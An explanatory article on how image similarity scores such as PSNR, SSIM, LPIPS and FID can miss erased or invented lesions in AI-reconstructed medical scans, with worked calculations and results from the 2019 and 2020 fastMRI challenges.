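# How image similarity scores miss, and sometimes reward, false structures in medical and scientific images

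## How images are reconstructed or generated, and how they are scored

Image reconstruction computes a picture from the signals that a scanner, microscope or telescope records. Every magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and computed tomography (CT) scan depends on it. Over the past decade, researchers have used neural networks for more and more of this work. These programs learn what a finished picture should look like from large collections of earlier images. Similar networks sharpen coarse images, convert one kind of scan into another, and generate scans that don't come from any real patient.

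Developers usually grade the results with scores such as PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID, each of which reduces a comparison of images to one number. The score can be good even when an image shows a blood vessel the patient does not have or omits a real tumour. Researchers call such false content a hallucination, though they disagree about how broadly to define the term.

### From measurements to a picture

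In a review of MRI reconstruction, Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, write the recording process as

$$y = A(x) + n$$

Here x is the true image, y is the recorded data and n is noise. A is the forward model, the mathematical description of how an object produces the measurements. Reconstruction means solving the equation for x, given y.

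An MRI scanner uses magnetic fields to make the body emit a faint signal. A receiver coil picks up this signal as a set of spatial frequencies rather than pixels. These frequencies describe how strongly the image varies at each scale and in each direction, and they form a grid called k-space. The centre of the grid holds the broad shapes, and the outer parts hold edges and fine detail. If the scanner fills the whole grid, a standard operation called the inverse Fourier transform turns it into an image whose only error is noise.

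Filling the grid is slow, and an examination can easily take more than 30 minutes. Scanners therefore skip part of it. The acceleration factor is the amount of data in a full scan divided by the amount collected. *fastMRI* (Zbontar, Knoll and colleagues, 2018) introduced a public collection of raw MRI data from 1,594 knee scans and 6,970 brain scans, all recorded in full, which many later studies use. Zbontar and colleagues imitate faster scans by deleting lines of k-space from the full recordings. They keep the central 8% of lines at fourfold acceleration and the central 4% at eightfold, and choose the other lines they keep at random for knees or at equal intervals for brains. In a grid of 320 lines, fourfold acceleration leaves about 80, including about 26 in the centre. The image made from all the lines serves as the reference image, which is treated as true.

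An undersampled scan leaves the values between the recorded lines unknown. Setting them to zero produces aliasing, in which copies of the anatomy overlap. Zbontar and colleagues point out that, for a single coil, infinitely many images are consistent with one undersampled scan. Scanners with several coils recover some of the missing information because each coil receives signal from a different position, but in 2018 this technique typically let clinics speed up scans by a factor of only two to three.

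CT upsampling leaves the same kind of gap by a simpler route. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, a study from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), started from normal CT images and shrank them:

$$X_L = (B \otimes X_N)\downarrow_s$$

X_N is the normal image, B is an optional blur and s is the shrinking factor. They left out the blur, added no noise and set s to 4. This widened each pixel from 0.48 mm to 1.92 mm, so each pixel in the small image covers the area of sixteen original pixels. A super-resolution program has to recover those sixteen. Many different full-size images shrink to the same small image, so the input alone is not enough to identify the right one.

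Older software settles the matter with a general rule about what images look like. It searches for the x that minimises

$$\|Ax - y\|^2 + \lambda R(x)$$

The first term, data consistency, measures the mismatch between a candidate image and the recorded data. The second, R, penalises unlikely images, and λ sets its weight. A common choice for R is total variation, which penalises changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. It suppresses aliasing and noise but tends to remove real detail too.

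A neural network learns from examples instead of following a hand-written rule. Developers give it thousands of pairs, each an incomplete measurement and the corresponding full image, and adjust its parameters until its outputs are close to the full images. Some of the best MRI networks alternate between pulling the image back towards the recorded data and using a trained network to remove whatever resembles noise or aliasing. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise over many small steps, combine the same two operations. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) splits each step into an update towards images that resemble the training set and an update towards agreement with the measurements y. The second update can correct the first where the measurements constrain the image, but elsewhere the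 result depends on the training set.

No cleverness in the network removes this problem entirely. Suppose that two realistic images, one with a small lesion and one without, would produce data that differ by less than the noise. A program that settles on one answer must then be wrong for one of the two patients. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, turned this observation into a theorem. Take all the realistic images that fit a given measurement and find the two that lie furthest apart. If a method's outputs are realistic, fit the data and cluster tightly around one answer, then for some object it will hallucinate details of any size up to half that distance. The same mathematics also gives a ceiling: a method whose outputs are realistic and fit the data cannot hallucinate a detail larger than the greatest such distance over all measurements.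 Lowering these limits takes different or better measurements, or firmer knowledge of which images are possible. (Mathematicians call the part of an image that leaves no trace at all in the measurements the null space.)

### Reconstruction, translation and synthesis

In reconstruction and super-resolution, a true image of the patient exists. In research, a full scan supplies the reference. Clinics normally have no such reference, because they use a fast scan to avoid the slower full one.

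Translation turns one type of image into another. *Synthetic MRI from radiotherapy planning CT images for Head‐and‐Neck Cancer* made MRI-like images from CT scans and compared them with real MRI. Before scoring, it rescaled the brightness of both images, then adjusted the brightness distribution of the synthetic one to match the real one. This is a reasonable way to remove differences of scale, but an overall error in brightness no longer worsens the score.

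In image translation, a reference may exist, but the input can lack the information that the output is meant to show. Positron emission tomography (PET) with a sugar-like tracer maps how much glucose tissue takes up, which an ordinary MRI scan does not measure. A network that produces PET from MRI therefore has to infer uptake from anatomy. In *DREAM*, a position paper on nuclear medicine, Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) show a generated PET image with falsely raised uptake in the temporoparietal region of the brain, an error they warn could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The word "translation" is used loosely, and Dohmen, Klemens and colleagues (2025) also apply it to changes of resolution and noise level in *Similarity and quality metrics for MR image-to-image translation*.

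Synthesis makes new images that belong to no patient, for instance to enlarge a dataset for training another program. These images cannot be checked pixel by pixel because no true image exists, even in principle. A synthetic chest X-ray with an odd shadow does not misrepresent any patient, but it can still show impossible anatomy, and a collection of synthetic images can contain too many or too few cases of a disease.

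### PSNR and SSIM

Peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, starts from the mean squared error: subtract the reference v from the output v̂ at every pixel, square the differences and average them over all n pixels. In the form that Zbontar and colleagues use,

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\max(v)^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\|\hat v - v\|^2$$

The score is in decibels, and higher is better. A gain of 10 decibels means the average squared error fell to a tenth, and a gain of 3 means it roughly halved. The formula doesn't include position, so an error in a tumour lowers the score as much as an equal error in the background. An error of ten brightness units in one pixel also lowers the score as much as an error of one unit in each of a hundred pixels.

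The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows instead of single pixels. For a window a in the output and the same window b in the reference, it multiplies two fractions, one for brightness and one for contrast and pattern:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{c_1 + 2\mu_a\mu_b}{c_1 + \mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2} \times \frac{c_2 + 2\sigma_{ab}}{c_2 + \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}$$

The μ terms are average brightness, and the σ² terms are variances, which measure contrast. The σ with both subscripts is the covariance, which shows whether the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. A value of 1 means the windows are identical. The score for the image is the average over all window positions. In fastMRI the window is 7 pixels square, so an image of 320 by 320 pixels has nearly 100,000 positions, and the window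 overlaps a false spot 5 pixels across in 121 of them.

PSNR and SSIM can rank the same images in opposite orders. Zbontar and colleagues reconstructed single-coil knee scans at fourfold acceleration, using several weights for the total variation penalty. On scans without fat suppression, increasing the weight from 0.001 to 0.1 raised PSNR from 30.4 to 30.9 decibels but lowered SSIM from 0.641 to 0.575. The higher weight produced smoother images that lacked the fine texture of the originals, and smoothing adds little to the squared error from which PSNR is calculated.

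Neither formula accounts for diagnosis. In *ESR Essentials*, practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) tell radiologists that these scores do not necessarily reflect diagnostic quality and that human evaluation should always accompany them. They add that an image with poor PSNR and SSIM may still be perfectly usable if the key finding is clear.

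### LPIPS and FID

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, came out of dissatisfaction with PSNR and SSIM as stand-ins for the human eye. Blur, for example, looks bad to people and costs little in squared error. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, proposed to compare images by the internal outputs, or features, of a network that others had already trained to recognise objects in photographs. Such a network is called a feature extractor. The distance between a reference x and an output x₀ is

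$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\|^2$$

Each of the network's several layers l gives an H_l by W_l grid of features. The formula normalises the features ŷ at each grid point, subtracts one image's features from the other's, multiplies the differences by weights w_l, squares them, averages over the grid and sums the results across layers. Lower scores are better, and identical images score zero.

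The weights come from 484,000 human judgments collected by Zhang and colleagues. For most of these, people saw a patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and chose the version closer to the original. Each judgment took about three seconds. Averaged over six test sets, unadjusted network features agreed with people's choices 67% to 69% of the time, compared with 63% for both SSIM and plain pixel error. People agreed with each other only about 74% of the time.

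That is good evidence that the features track what looks similar in a photograph. The design of the experiment gives some reason to doubt that they also track what is true in a scan. The patches measured 64 by 64 pixels, partly to keep high-level meaning out of the judgments, but a radiologist has to judge what a bright spot means.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, FID, also uses a feature extractor but drops the pairing of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it to grade generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The recipe is to pass all the real images through Inception-v3, a network trained on photographs, and to record the mean m_w and covariance C_w of the features. Then do the same with the generated images, 50,000 of them in the original experiments, to obtain m and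 C. The score is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m-m_w\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first part of the FID formula compares the average features of the images in each set. The rest, in which Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, compares how the features in each set vary around their average. A lower score is better. In the original tests, FID rose steadily as the experimenters added noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to photographs, or mixed unrelated pictures into a set of faces. Those disturbances were spread through the set, whereas a fault in one image out of 50,000 shifts the average by only a fifty-thousandth of the change in that image's features.

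FID does not pair images, so it can score synthesized images, for which the other three scores have no reference. This is a weakness in reconstruction, because a program that produced a perfect scan for every patient in a test set but shuffled the scans so that each patient got someone else's would still have an FID of zero.

| Score | What it compares | Better value | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
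| PSNR | One output and its reference, by pixel | Higher | A reference for each image |
| SSIM | One output and its reference, by window | Higher, up to 1 | A reference for each image |
| LPIPS | One output and its reference, by network features | Lower, down to 0 | A reference for each image |
| FID | A set of outputs and a set of real images, by network features | Lower, down to 0 | Any suitable set of real images |

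### What counts as a hallucination

Xia and colleagues reviewed how medical imaging papers use the word "hallucination" and found contradictory definitions. Some authors count only added tissue, while others also count real structures that vanish. Some require the false content to look real, while others include dream-like nonsense. Authors also disagree over whether conventional software can hallucinate or only AI can.

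They recommend defining a hallucination narrowly, as an AI-generated abnormality or artifact that looks realistic but is false when compared with a reference scan. If the software paints normal tissue over a real lesion, they call it a general error instead. This distinction is hard to maintain. Two of their own illustrations, from heart scans that map blood flow, are labeled "false negative perfusion". If that phrase has its usual meaning, the software hid a real defect, which their definition excludes.

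Kc and colleagues count both the addition of false structures and the removal of true ones as hallucinations. Unlike the streaks around a metal implant, a hallucination in their sense is hard for a reader to spot without the true image. They also apply their detection method, which compares small patches of output and reference, to conventional software with no neural network. Including removals seems the better choice for patient safety, because a missed tumour is at least as serious as an invented one, and a definition that leaves removals out will make software that erases real structures appear free of hallucinations.

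Jin and colleagues' definition requires that the reconstruction procedure introduced or substantially amplified the content, that the content looks meaningful and not like random noise, and that it is unfaithful to the true image. Blur, missing texture and small pixel errors do not qualify. Jin and colleagues distinguish Type I, visible artifacts that a viewer can often identify from the output alone, from Type II, plausible details that a viewer can identify as false only by comparing the output with the true image.

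In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) classify hallucinations by whether they are consistent with the measurements. An intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with them, so applying the forward model A to the output x̂ gives a different result from applying it to the true image x, A(x̂) ≠ A(x). An extrinsic hallucination is consistent with the measurements, A(x̂) = A(x), but still wrong. (Their formula for extrinsic hallucinations also requires the two sides to differ after an inversion of A, which is impossible if they are equal. They evidently meant that x̂ differs from x.) Software can detect intrinsic hallucinations without a reference image by applying the forward model to its own output and comparing the result with y. Detecting extrinsic ones requires the true image or knowledge of the anatomy.

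Real data contain noise, so such a check needs a tolerance, and Iagaru and colleagues include one. By their definition, a method hallucinates a detail when the true image altered by that detail would still be realistic, and the output is close to that altered image and far from the true one. They prove that if the output also fits the data to within the noise, the false detail can change the measurements by at most twice the noise level. The definition also covers removed details, such as an erased lesion. They leave experts in each application to decide what counts as "close", since "hallucination is a fuzzy concept itself".

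These differences change the count even for a single image. Kc and colleagues show an abdominal CT slice that they shrank fourfold and then enlarged again with a GAN. The output splits one continuous loop of bowel into two and adds a plaque-like structure. Both changes look natural until one sees the original. Suppose the same output had three more faults: a small lesion replaced by normal-looking tissue, a vessel with a blurred edge, and a bone with a visibly impossible outline.

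| Fault | Additions and removals that readers cannot easily spot | Realistic additions only | Introduced content, plausible or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bowel loop shown as two | Yes | Yes | Yes, Type II |
| Plaque-like structure | Yes | Yes | Yes, Type II |
| Lesion replaced by normal-looking tissue (supposed) | Yes | No | Arguable |
| Blurred vessel edge (supposed) | No | No | No |
| Impossible bone outline (supposed) | No | No | Yes, Type I |
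| **Total** | **3** | **2** | **3 or 4** |

The columns follow the definitions of Kc and colleagues, Xia and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues. Two of the columns can have the same total of three faults but include different ones. The replaced lesion is arguable in the last column because it depends on whether the normal-looking tissue is considered new content or the lesion is considered missing detail.

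To tell whether each of the two real faults is intrinsic or extrinsic, one would have to shrink the output fourfold again and compare it with the small image that the network received. The small image has pixels of 1.92 mm, so a false plaque several millimetres wide would probably cause a mismatch, which would make it intrinsic. A false gap in the bowel much thinner than one of those pixels might cause no mismatch. It would then be extrinsic, and only a comparison with the original scan would reveal it.

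## One small brain lesion: how little PSNR and SSIM change when it is erased

Even when the original scan is available, a fault can leave PSNR and SSIM almost unchanged, because both average the comparison over the whole image. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, a review of 263 studies, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculated how much one fault can change PSNR. Few of the studies recorded both a score and a radiologist's assessment.

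### The cost in PSNR

Divide the brain into the lesion and everything else. If the lesion fills a fraction f of the volume, the mean squared error is a weighted average of the errors in the two parts:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = f\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{lesion}} + (1-f)\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{rest}}$$

Let r be the error inside the lesion divided by the error outside it. Replacing the lesion's error with r times the error elsewhere gives

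$$\mathrm{MSE} = \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{rest}}\,\bigl[1 + f(r-1)\bigr]$$

If the software had rendered the lesion as accurately as the rest of the brain, r would be 1 and so would the bracket. PSNR depends on the logarithm of the mean squared error, so getting the lesion wrong lowers it by

$$|\Delta\mathrm{PSNR}| = 10\log_{10}\bigl(1 + f(r-1)\bigr)$$

The review's main example is a lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain, with a volume of 100 cubic millimetres. As a sphere it would be 5.8 mm across, just large enough to make out on an ordinary stroke scan. In a 1.4-litre brain, the lesion's share of the volume, f, is 100 divided by 1,400,000, or about 71 millionths. With r at 100, erasing the lesion lowers PSNR by 0.03 decibels.

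Suppose the typical error outside the lesion is 2% of the peak brightness, which corresponds to a PSNR of 34 decibels. If r is 100, the squared error inside the lesion is 100 times larger, so the error itself is ten times larger, or 20% of the peak. The software would make an error of this size if it completely erased a lesion that was brighter than the surrounding tissue by 20% of the peak.

| Lesion volume | Diameter as a sphere | Share of a 1.4-litre brain | PSNR loss, r = 100 | PSNR loss, r = 1,000 |
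|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm³ | 2.1 mm | 3.6 millionths | 0.0015 dB | 0.015 dB |
| 100 mm³ | 5.8 mm | 71 millionths | 0.03 dB | 0.30 dB |
| 500 mm³ | 9.8 mm | 357 millionths | 0.15 dB | 1.3 dB |

The smallest of these is the size of a microbleed, a tiny spot of bleeding. Clinical diffusion scans, the usual kind for acute stroke, have volume elements of 12 to 20 cubic millimetres and cannot resolve it. Mai and colleagues therefore apply the smallest figure only to the finer scans radiologists use to look for microbleeds.

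Mai and colleagues describe their values as computed bounds, not measurements. They assume a uniform error outside the lesion and choose r freely. The last column, which is not theirs, shows how much the result depends on r. In the scan imagined above, an r of 1,000 would mean a lesion brighter than its surroundings by 63% of the peak, which a fresh infarct on a diffusion scan might approach. Erasing such a lesion could therefore lower PSNR by more than 0.03 decibels. A more accurate reconstruction also raises r, because the background error is then smaller relative to the same lost lesion. Still, even a drop of 0.30 decibels is smaller than the half decibel that Zbontar and colleagues gained on knee scans just by smoothing them more heavily.

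The review overstates its case when it concludes that 0.03 decibels is below the precision at which people report PSNR. Its own graph gives that precision as 0.01 decibels, so a drop from 34.00 to 33.97 would appear in a results table. But nobody could tell what caused the drop, because it would be the same if the typical error everywhere in the brain rose from 2% to 2.007% of the peak.

Scoring each slice separately helps, but averaging the scores loses the benefit. If the 1.4-litre brain is divided into 20 equal slices and the whole infarct lies in one of them, erasing it lowers that slice's PSNR by 0.57 decibels, which is large enough to notice, but lowers the average over all 20 by only 0.029 decibels.

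Mai and colleagues suggest that authors who claim to preserve small lesions should report, next to the PSNR, how much it would change if the smallest lesion were erased. This would take one line and no new data. Authors would also have to state r, since the table shows that a different r can alter the result tenfold.

They also describe one clinical case that resembles the calculation. Two neuroradiologists compared a two-minute brain scan, reconstructed using machine learning, with a ten-minute scan in 66 paired examinations. They rated overall diagnostic quality as no different and agreed on the main diagnosis in 65 pairs. In the remaining pair, a pinpoint spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan had thicker slices in different positions, so the reconstruction may not be the cause.

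### The cost in SSIM

SSIM averages over windows, so the sum starts by counting the windows that a fault touches. Take a false structure 12 pixels square in a slice of 320 by 320 pixels, and a window 11 pixels square. Along each axis the window overlaps the structure in 12 + 11 − 1 = 22 positions, which makes 22 × 22 = 484 positions in all. With one window centred on every pixel there are 102,400. If the local score in those 484 windows drops from 0.95 to 0.30, the mean drops by

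$$\frac{484}{102{,}400}\times(0.95-0.30)\approx 0.003$$

These numbers are an illustration and do not come from a scan. Unlike the PSNR figure, the drop in SSIM has a firm limit. The lowest possible local score is −1, and even if all 484 windows scored −1, the mean would fall by only 0.009. Gaps of a few thousandths also separated some leading entries in the fastMRI challenges, which are public contests in MRI reconstruction.

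The assumed fall to 0.30 is generous for a faint lesion, because of the constants in the SSIM formula. *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (2026) ties both constants to L, the brightness range, and sets L to the maximum of the whole three-dimensional scan. In common implementations c₂ is (0.03L)². Now suppose that the true image has a lesion in the window and the output is flat there. The output's variance and the covariance are both zero, and the fraction for contrast and pattern shrinks to

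$$\frac{c_2}{c_2+\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of brightness in the true window. If σ is 4.6% of L, the fraction is 0.30. If σ is 1% of L, it is 0.90, so a faint lesion can vanish completely while the windows over it still score about 0.9. Dohmen and colleagues warn that a large L pushes SSIM towards 1 and makes it uninformative.

Their experiment gives measured values to compare with these calculations. They took brain MRI slices from 100 patients with tumours and copied part of one half of the brain, mirrored, over the other. Most slices had a tumour on one side only, so this could add a second tumour or remove the only one. The altered images had a median SSIM of 0.95 and a median PSNR of 30.8 decibels. Adding random noise, which changes no anatomy, gave a similar median PSNR of 31.5 decibels but a median SSIM of only 0.58. The medians cover five strengths of each distortion,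 and the weakest mirroring replaced only a tenth of the half, so it may often have missed the tumour. The slices also had large black borders, which tend to raise SSIM.

### Why an invented lesion costs the same as an erased one

Software that erases a lesion gets the same PSNR and SSIM as software that adds the same lesion to an otherwise identical image, so neither score can show which error occurred. Both errors involve the same two images, with the truth and the output swapped. Swapping them reverses the sign of the difference at every pixel, but PSNR uses squared differences, so it stays the same. The SSIM formula also gives the same result when its two windows are swapped.

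Erasing a lesion and inventing the same one no longer score equally if the brightness range comes from only one of the two images, which is why Dohmen and colleagues recommend taking it from both. The fastMRI formula for PSNR uses the maximum of the reference. If the lesion is 10% brighter than anything else in the scan, erasing it gives a PSNR 0.83 decibels higher than inventing it, because the reference that contains the lesion has a higher maximum. That difference is far larger than the 0.03 decibels in the main example.

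Doctors have reason to weigh the two errors differently, since an erased stroke may go untreated and an invented one may lead to needless treatment. Mai and colleagues sketch an error formula that does so:

$$\alpha\sum_{\text{lesion}}\max(0,\,X_i-\hat X_i)^2+\beta\sum_{\text{background}}(\hat X_i-X_i)^2,\qquad \alpha\gg\beta$$

X is the true image and X̂ is the output. The first term penalises only lesion pixels that the output makes too dark, which suits a bright lesion. A microbleed looks dark on the scans that show it best, so erasing it might not increase that term at all. A small β also means that the penalty for adding a false lesion to healthy tissue is small.

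### When the reference is wrong

PSNR and SSIM measure how closely an image matches a reference, even if the reference is flawed. If the patient moved during the full scan, the reference contains ghosts, and an output without them scores lower. Mai and colleagues found 69 studies that relied solely on a full scan as their reference. They also describe a blinded study in which two neuroradiologists rated 28 clinical scans blurred or ghosted by real movement, before and after a network corrected them. The neuroradiologists rated the artifacts as significantly milder after correction. PSNR and SSIM could not have shown this improvement, because the only available reference was the damaged scan.

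The reference image itself can contain false lesions. One conventional filter for susceptibility-weighted MRI, a type of scan used to find microbleeds, can create dots that look like microbleeds. An output that correctly left out these dots would score worse than one that reproduced them.

Misalignment causes a similar problem. Dohmen and colleagues shifted their brain slices by 2.4 pixels along each axis, a distance chosen to be barely visible. SSIM fell to 0.83 and PSNR to 26.4 decibels, both well below the medians for the mirrored brains. These scores would therefore rate a 2.4-pixel movement of the patient's head as a worse software error than a tumour on the wrong side. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of work on retinal photographs, also notes that SSIM may respond too little to small local changes that matter medically and that it reacts to displacements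 that hardly affect quality.

Studies that delete lines from a full recording avoid misalignment because the reference and the output come from the same scan, whereas studies that turn CT into MRI have to align two separate examinations.

### Scoring only the region that matters

Averaging over the whole brain hides the lesion, so the remedy is to average over a smaller region. When PSNR is computed only inside the lesion's outline, f is 1 and the PSNR loss is 10 log₁₀ r. For the 100 cubic millimetre infarct with r at 100, the loss is 20 decibels, compared with 0.03 over the whole brain. The outline need not be exact, since a cube around the lesion measuring 10 mm on each side, with ten times the lesion's volume, still gives a loss of 10.4 decibels.

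*Standardized Images and Evaluation Metrics for Tomography* (2026) recommends marking the same region of interest on every reconstruction being compared, and warns that two images with similar overall SSIM can differ markedly inside that region. Some developers already evaluate images by region. For example, *A cross-modal generative model for incomplete and degraded prostate MRI* (2026) reports error separately for the prostate, its boundary and the surrounding tissue, and also measures each lesion's contrast and position.

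Chen, Johnson and Lui (2023), in *Effect of pathology on quantitative metrics of image reconstruction*, measured PSNR and SSIM inside boxes that a radiologist had drawn around abnormalities in 1,001 fastMRI brain scans. They reconstructed the images with networks trained on other scans, one network for each even acceleration factor from 2 to 12, and compared the scores with those from random boxes of the same size on the same slices. At low acceleration, the scores were similar in both kinds of box. Beyond sixfold, they fell faster in the boxes with abnormalities. This suggests that the networks lost diseased tissue sooner than healthy tissue, though a low score does not show whether a lesion vanished or only blurred.

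The boxes existed because a radiologist had already found the abnormalities. The reference image shows where an erased lesion was, but an invented lesion can appear anywhere, including in tissue that no one had reason to mark. Searching the whole image for the window with the lowest SSIM would often lead to an area with no labelled abnormality, because Chen and colleagues also found large errors and low SSIM in such areas, especially at the edges of the image.

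In *Does FLAIR super-resolution erase or hallucinate small white-matter lesions?*, Khodakarami, Li and colleagues (2026) had to count erased and invented lesions in different ways. They used MRI scans of 29 older adults on which an expert had outlined 2,597 white-matter lesions, most under 3 mm across. They simulated scans with slices 3 or 5 mm thick, restored the fine slices with three methods, and ran a lesion-outlining program on the results. To count erasures, they checked which of the expert's lesions the program found on the original scan but not on the restored one. To count inventions, they had to take everything the program marked on the restored scan and discard whatever overlapped the expert's outlines or the program's marks on the original.

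Erasing lesions was a much bigger problem than inventing them. With 5 mm slices, the best method lost 38% of the lesions that the program had found on the originals, and with 3 mm slices it lost 24%. Invented lesions were few at every size. However, one method raised the total lesion volume to 54% above the expert's figure, mostly by enlarging real lesions, and a count of separate false lesions doesn't include this enlargement.

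The count of invented lesions could also be too high or too low. Some of them may be real lesions that the expert missed. The program may have overlooked small false lesions, since it found just 44% of the real lesions under 3 mm even on the original scans.

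## The fastMRI challenges: false vessels in high-scoring brain scans

The arithmetic shows that a network could invent or erase a small structure and still score well. The fastMRI challenges of 2019 and 2020, two public contests run by New York University's medical school and Facebook's AI laboratory, give some idea of whether leading networks actually do. The organizers deleted most of the k-space data from full scans, gave research teams the rest, and used SSIM to choose finalists among the reconstructions. Radiologists then ranked the finalists.

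### Knee scans in 2019

Knoll, Murrell and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition*, describe the first challenge, which used the public collection of 1,594 knee examinations. Teams could train their networks on 973 of these and check them on another 199. The final test used 104 examinations for two multi-coil tracks, one at fourfold and one at eightfold acceleration, and 92 for a single-coil track at fourfold. The organisers included the eightfold track to see how the networks would fail, and did not expect it to produce usable images.

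Teams submitted 33 entries. Seven radiologists who specialise in bones and joints reviewed the four with the highest SSIM in each track. They looked at five randomly selected cases, with the full scans for comparison, and ranked the finalists by overall image quality. They also scored artifacts, sharpness, contrast relative to noise, and their confidence in making a diagnosis.

Facebook AI's *Results of the first fastMRI image reconstruction challenge* shows two reconstructions of the same knee from fourfold-accelerated scans. Radiologists ranked the one with the highest SSIM third and the one with the fourth-highest SSIM first. The organisers took this as a reason to let radiologists pick the winners. It is weaker evidence against SSIM than it looks, because the four finalists in the fourfold track were almost tied. In this table, lower is better in every column except SSIM.

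| Team, multi-coil fourfold track | SSIM | Mean rank (1 to 4) | Sharpness (1 to 4) | Artifacts (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philips & LUMC | 0.927 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.71 |
| MSDC-RNN | 0.927 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.57 |
| holykspace | 0.927 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| AM | 0.928 | 2.71 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

The radiologists' rankings were also close. Across the seven radiologists, the top two teams each had ranks totaling 16, and the bottom two each had 19. Three radiologists ranked one of the bottom two teams first, and the other four ranked it last. Differences in taste probably explain much of this disagreement, since the bottom two teams' images had fewer artifacts but were less sharp.

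In each of the other two tracks, five radiologists ranked the same submission first and two ranked it second. That submission also had the highest SSIM. PSNR agreed less well with the radiologists. In the single-coil track, the finalist they ranked last had the highest PSNR. Knoll and colleagues conclude that SSIM was consistent with the radiologists' preferences, which is fair for these rankings. A low SSIM was less informative about individual patients. In each track, all four finalists had their lowest SSIM on the same case, which was a noisier scan with no unusual anatomy.

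Ranking images by quality does not test whether a radiologist can find disease in them, which Knoll and colleagues list as a substantial limitation. They show two findings that disappeared. The full scan of one knee shows a subtle osteophyte, a small bony outgrowth, under the cartilage, but none of the four finalists' images at fourfold acceleration shows it. At eightfold, no finalist's image properly shows a tear in the meniscus, the pad of cartilage that cushions the knee, although the finalists' average SSIM in that track was about 0.90. Whether a patient has surgery can depend on a tear like this.

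The osteophyte was also missing from a conventional reconstruction that the organisers had tuned to maximise SSIM for that image. The undersampled data may therefore have held too little information for any method to show it. In both cases all the finalists lost the same structure, so ranking them could not have revealed the loss.

Knoll and colleagues saw no invented structures, even at eightfold acceleration. They add that no finalist used a generative adversarial network, the type of network people most often suspect of inventing detail, but one entry was a partial exception. In *Σ-net*, Schlemper, Qin and colleagues (2019) describe the holykspace entry, which reached the final of both multi-coil tracks, as a weighted average of several networks, one of which they had trained partly by the adversarial method. By their formula, that network contributed about 7.5% of the image inside the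 knee, so any false detail it produced would have been faint in the average.

### Brain scans in 2020

The second challenge, reported by Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021) in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, used 7,299 clinical brain scans and held back the full data of 894 for evaluation. The fourfold track used 303 of these and the eightfold track 262, all from Siemens scanners like those that had produced the training data. The other 329 came from GE and Philips scanners and made up a fourfold "Transfer" track, which tested whether networks still worked on machines they had not been trained for. Eight groups made 19 submissions.

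The organisers also changed the radiologists' task from judging general image quality to ranking the finalists by how well they showed the patient's pathology compared with the full scan. A neuroradiologist chose six cases for each track, including tumours, strokes and the after-effects of surgery, favouring subtle abnormalities for the fourfold track and more obvious ones for the eightfold track. The Philips scans came from volunteers, so the radiologists judged small age-related changes in those. Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience looked at the top three submissions by SSIM in each track, without knowing which team had made which.

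At fourfold acceleration, the top four teams all had a mean SSIM between 0.955 and 0.965. The next table compares the finalists' SSIM with the radiologists' judgments. Ranks run from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). Artifact scores run from 1 to 4, and a score of 3 means the artifacts would affect diagnosis.

| Track | Team | Mean SSIM | Mean rank | Artifact score | False structure in the published examples |
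|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 | 1.53 | None |
| Fourfold | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 | 1.75 | Vessels |
| Fourfold | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 | 1.81 | Vessels |
| Eightfold | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 | 1.67 | None |
| Eightfold | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 | 1.92 | Bright line resembling a fluid-filled cleft |
| Eightfold | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 | 1.86 | None |
| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 | 1.42 | None |
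| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 | 1.61 | None |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 | 3.08 | Groove or vessel |

### Where SSIM and the radiologists agreed

SSIM ranked these teams much as the radiologists did. AIRS Medical had the highest mean SSIM in all three tracks, and the radiologists ranked it first in each. In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave the best rank to the finalist with the highest SSIM. Picking one of the three finalists at random would have matched their choice in about six. Muckley and colleagues found a similar relation for PSNR. The order by SSIM differed from the order by mean rank only for ATB and Neurospin, whose SSIM scores were within 0.002 of each other.

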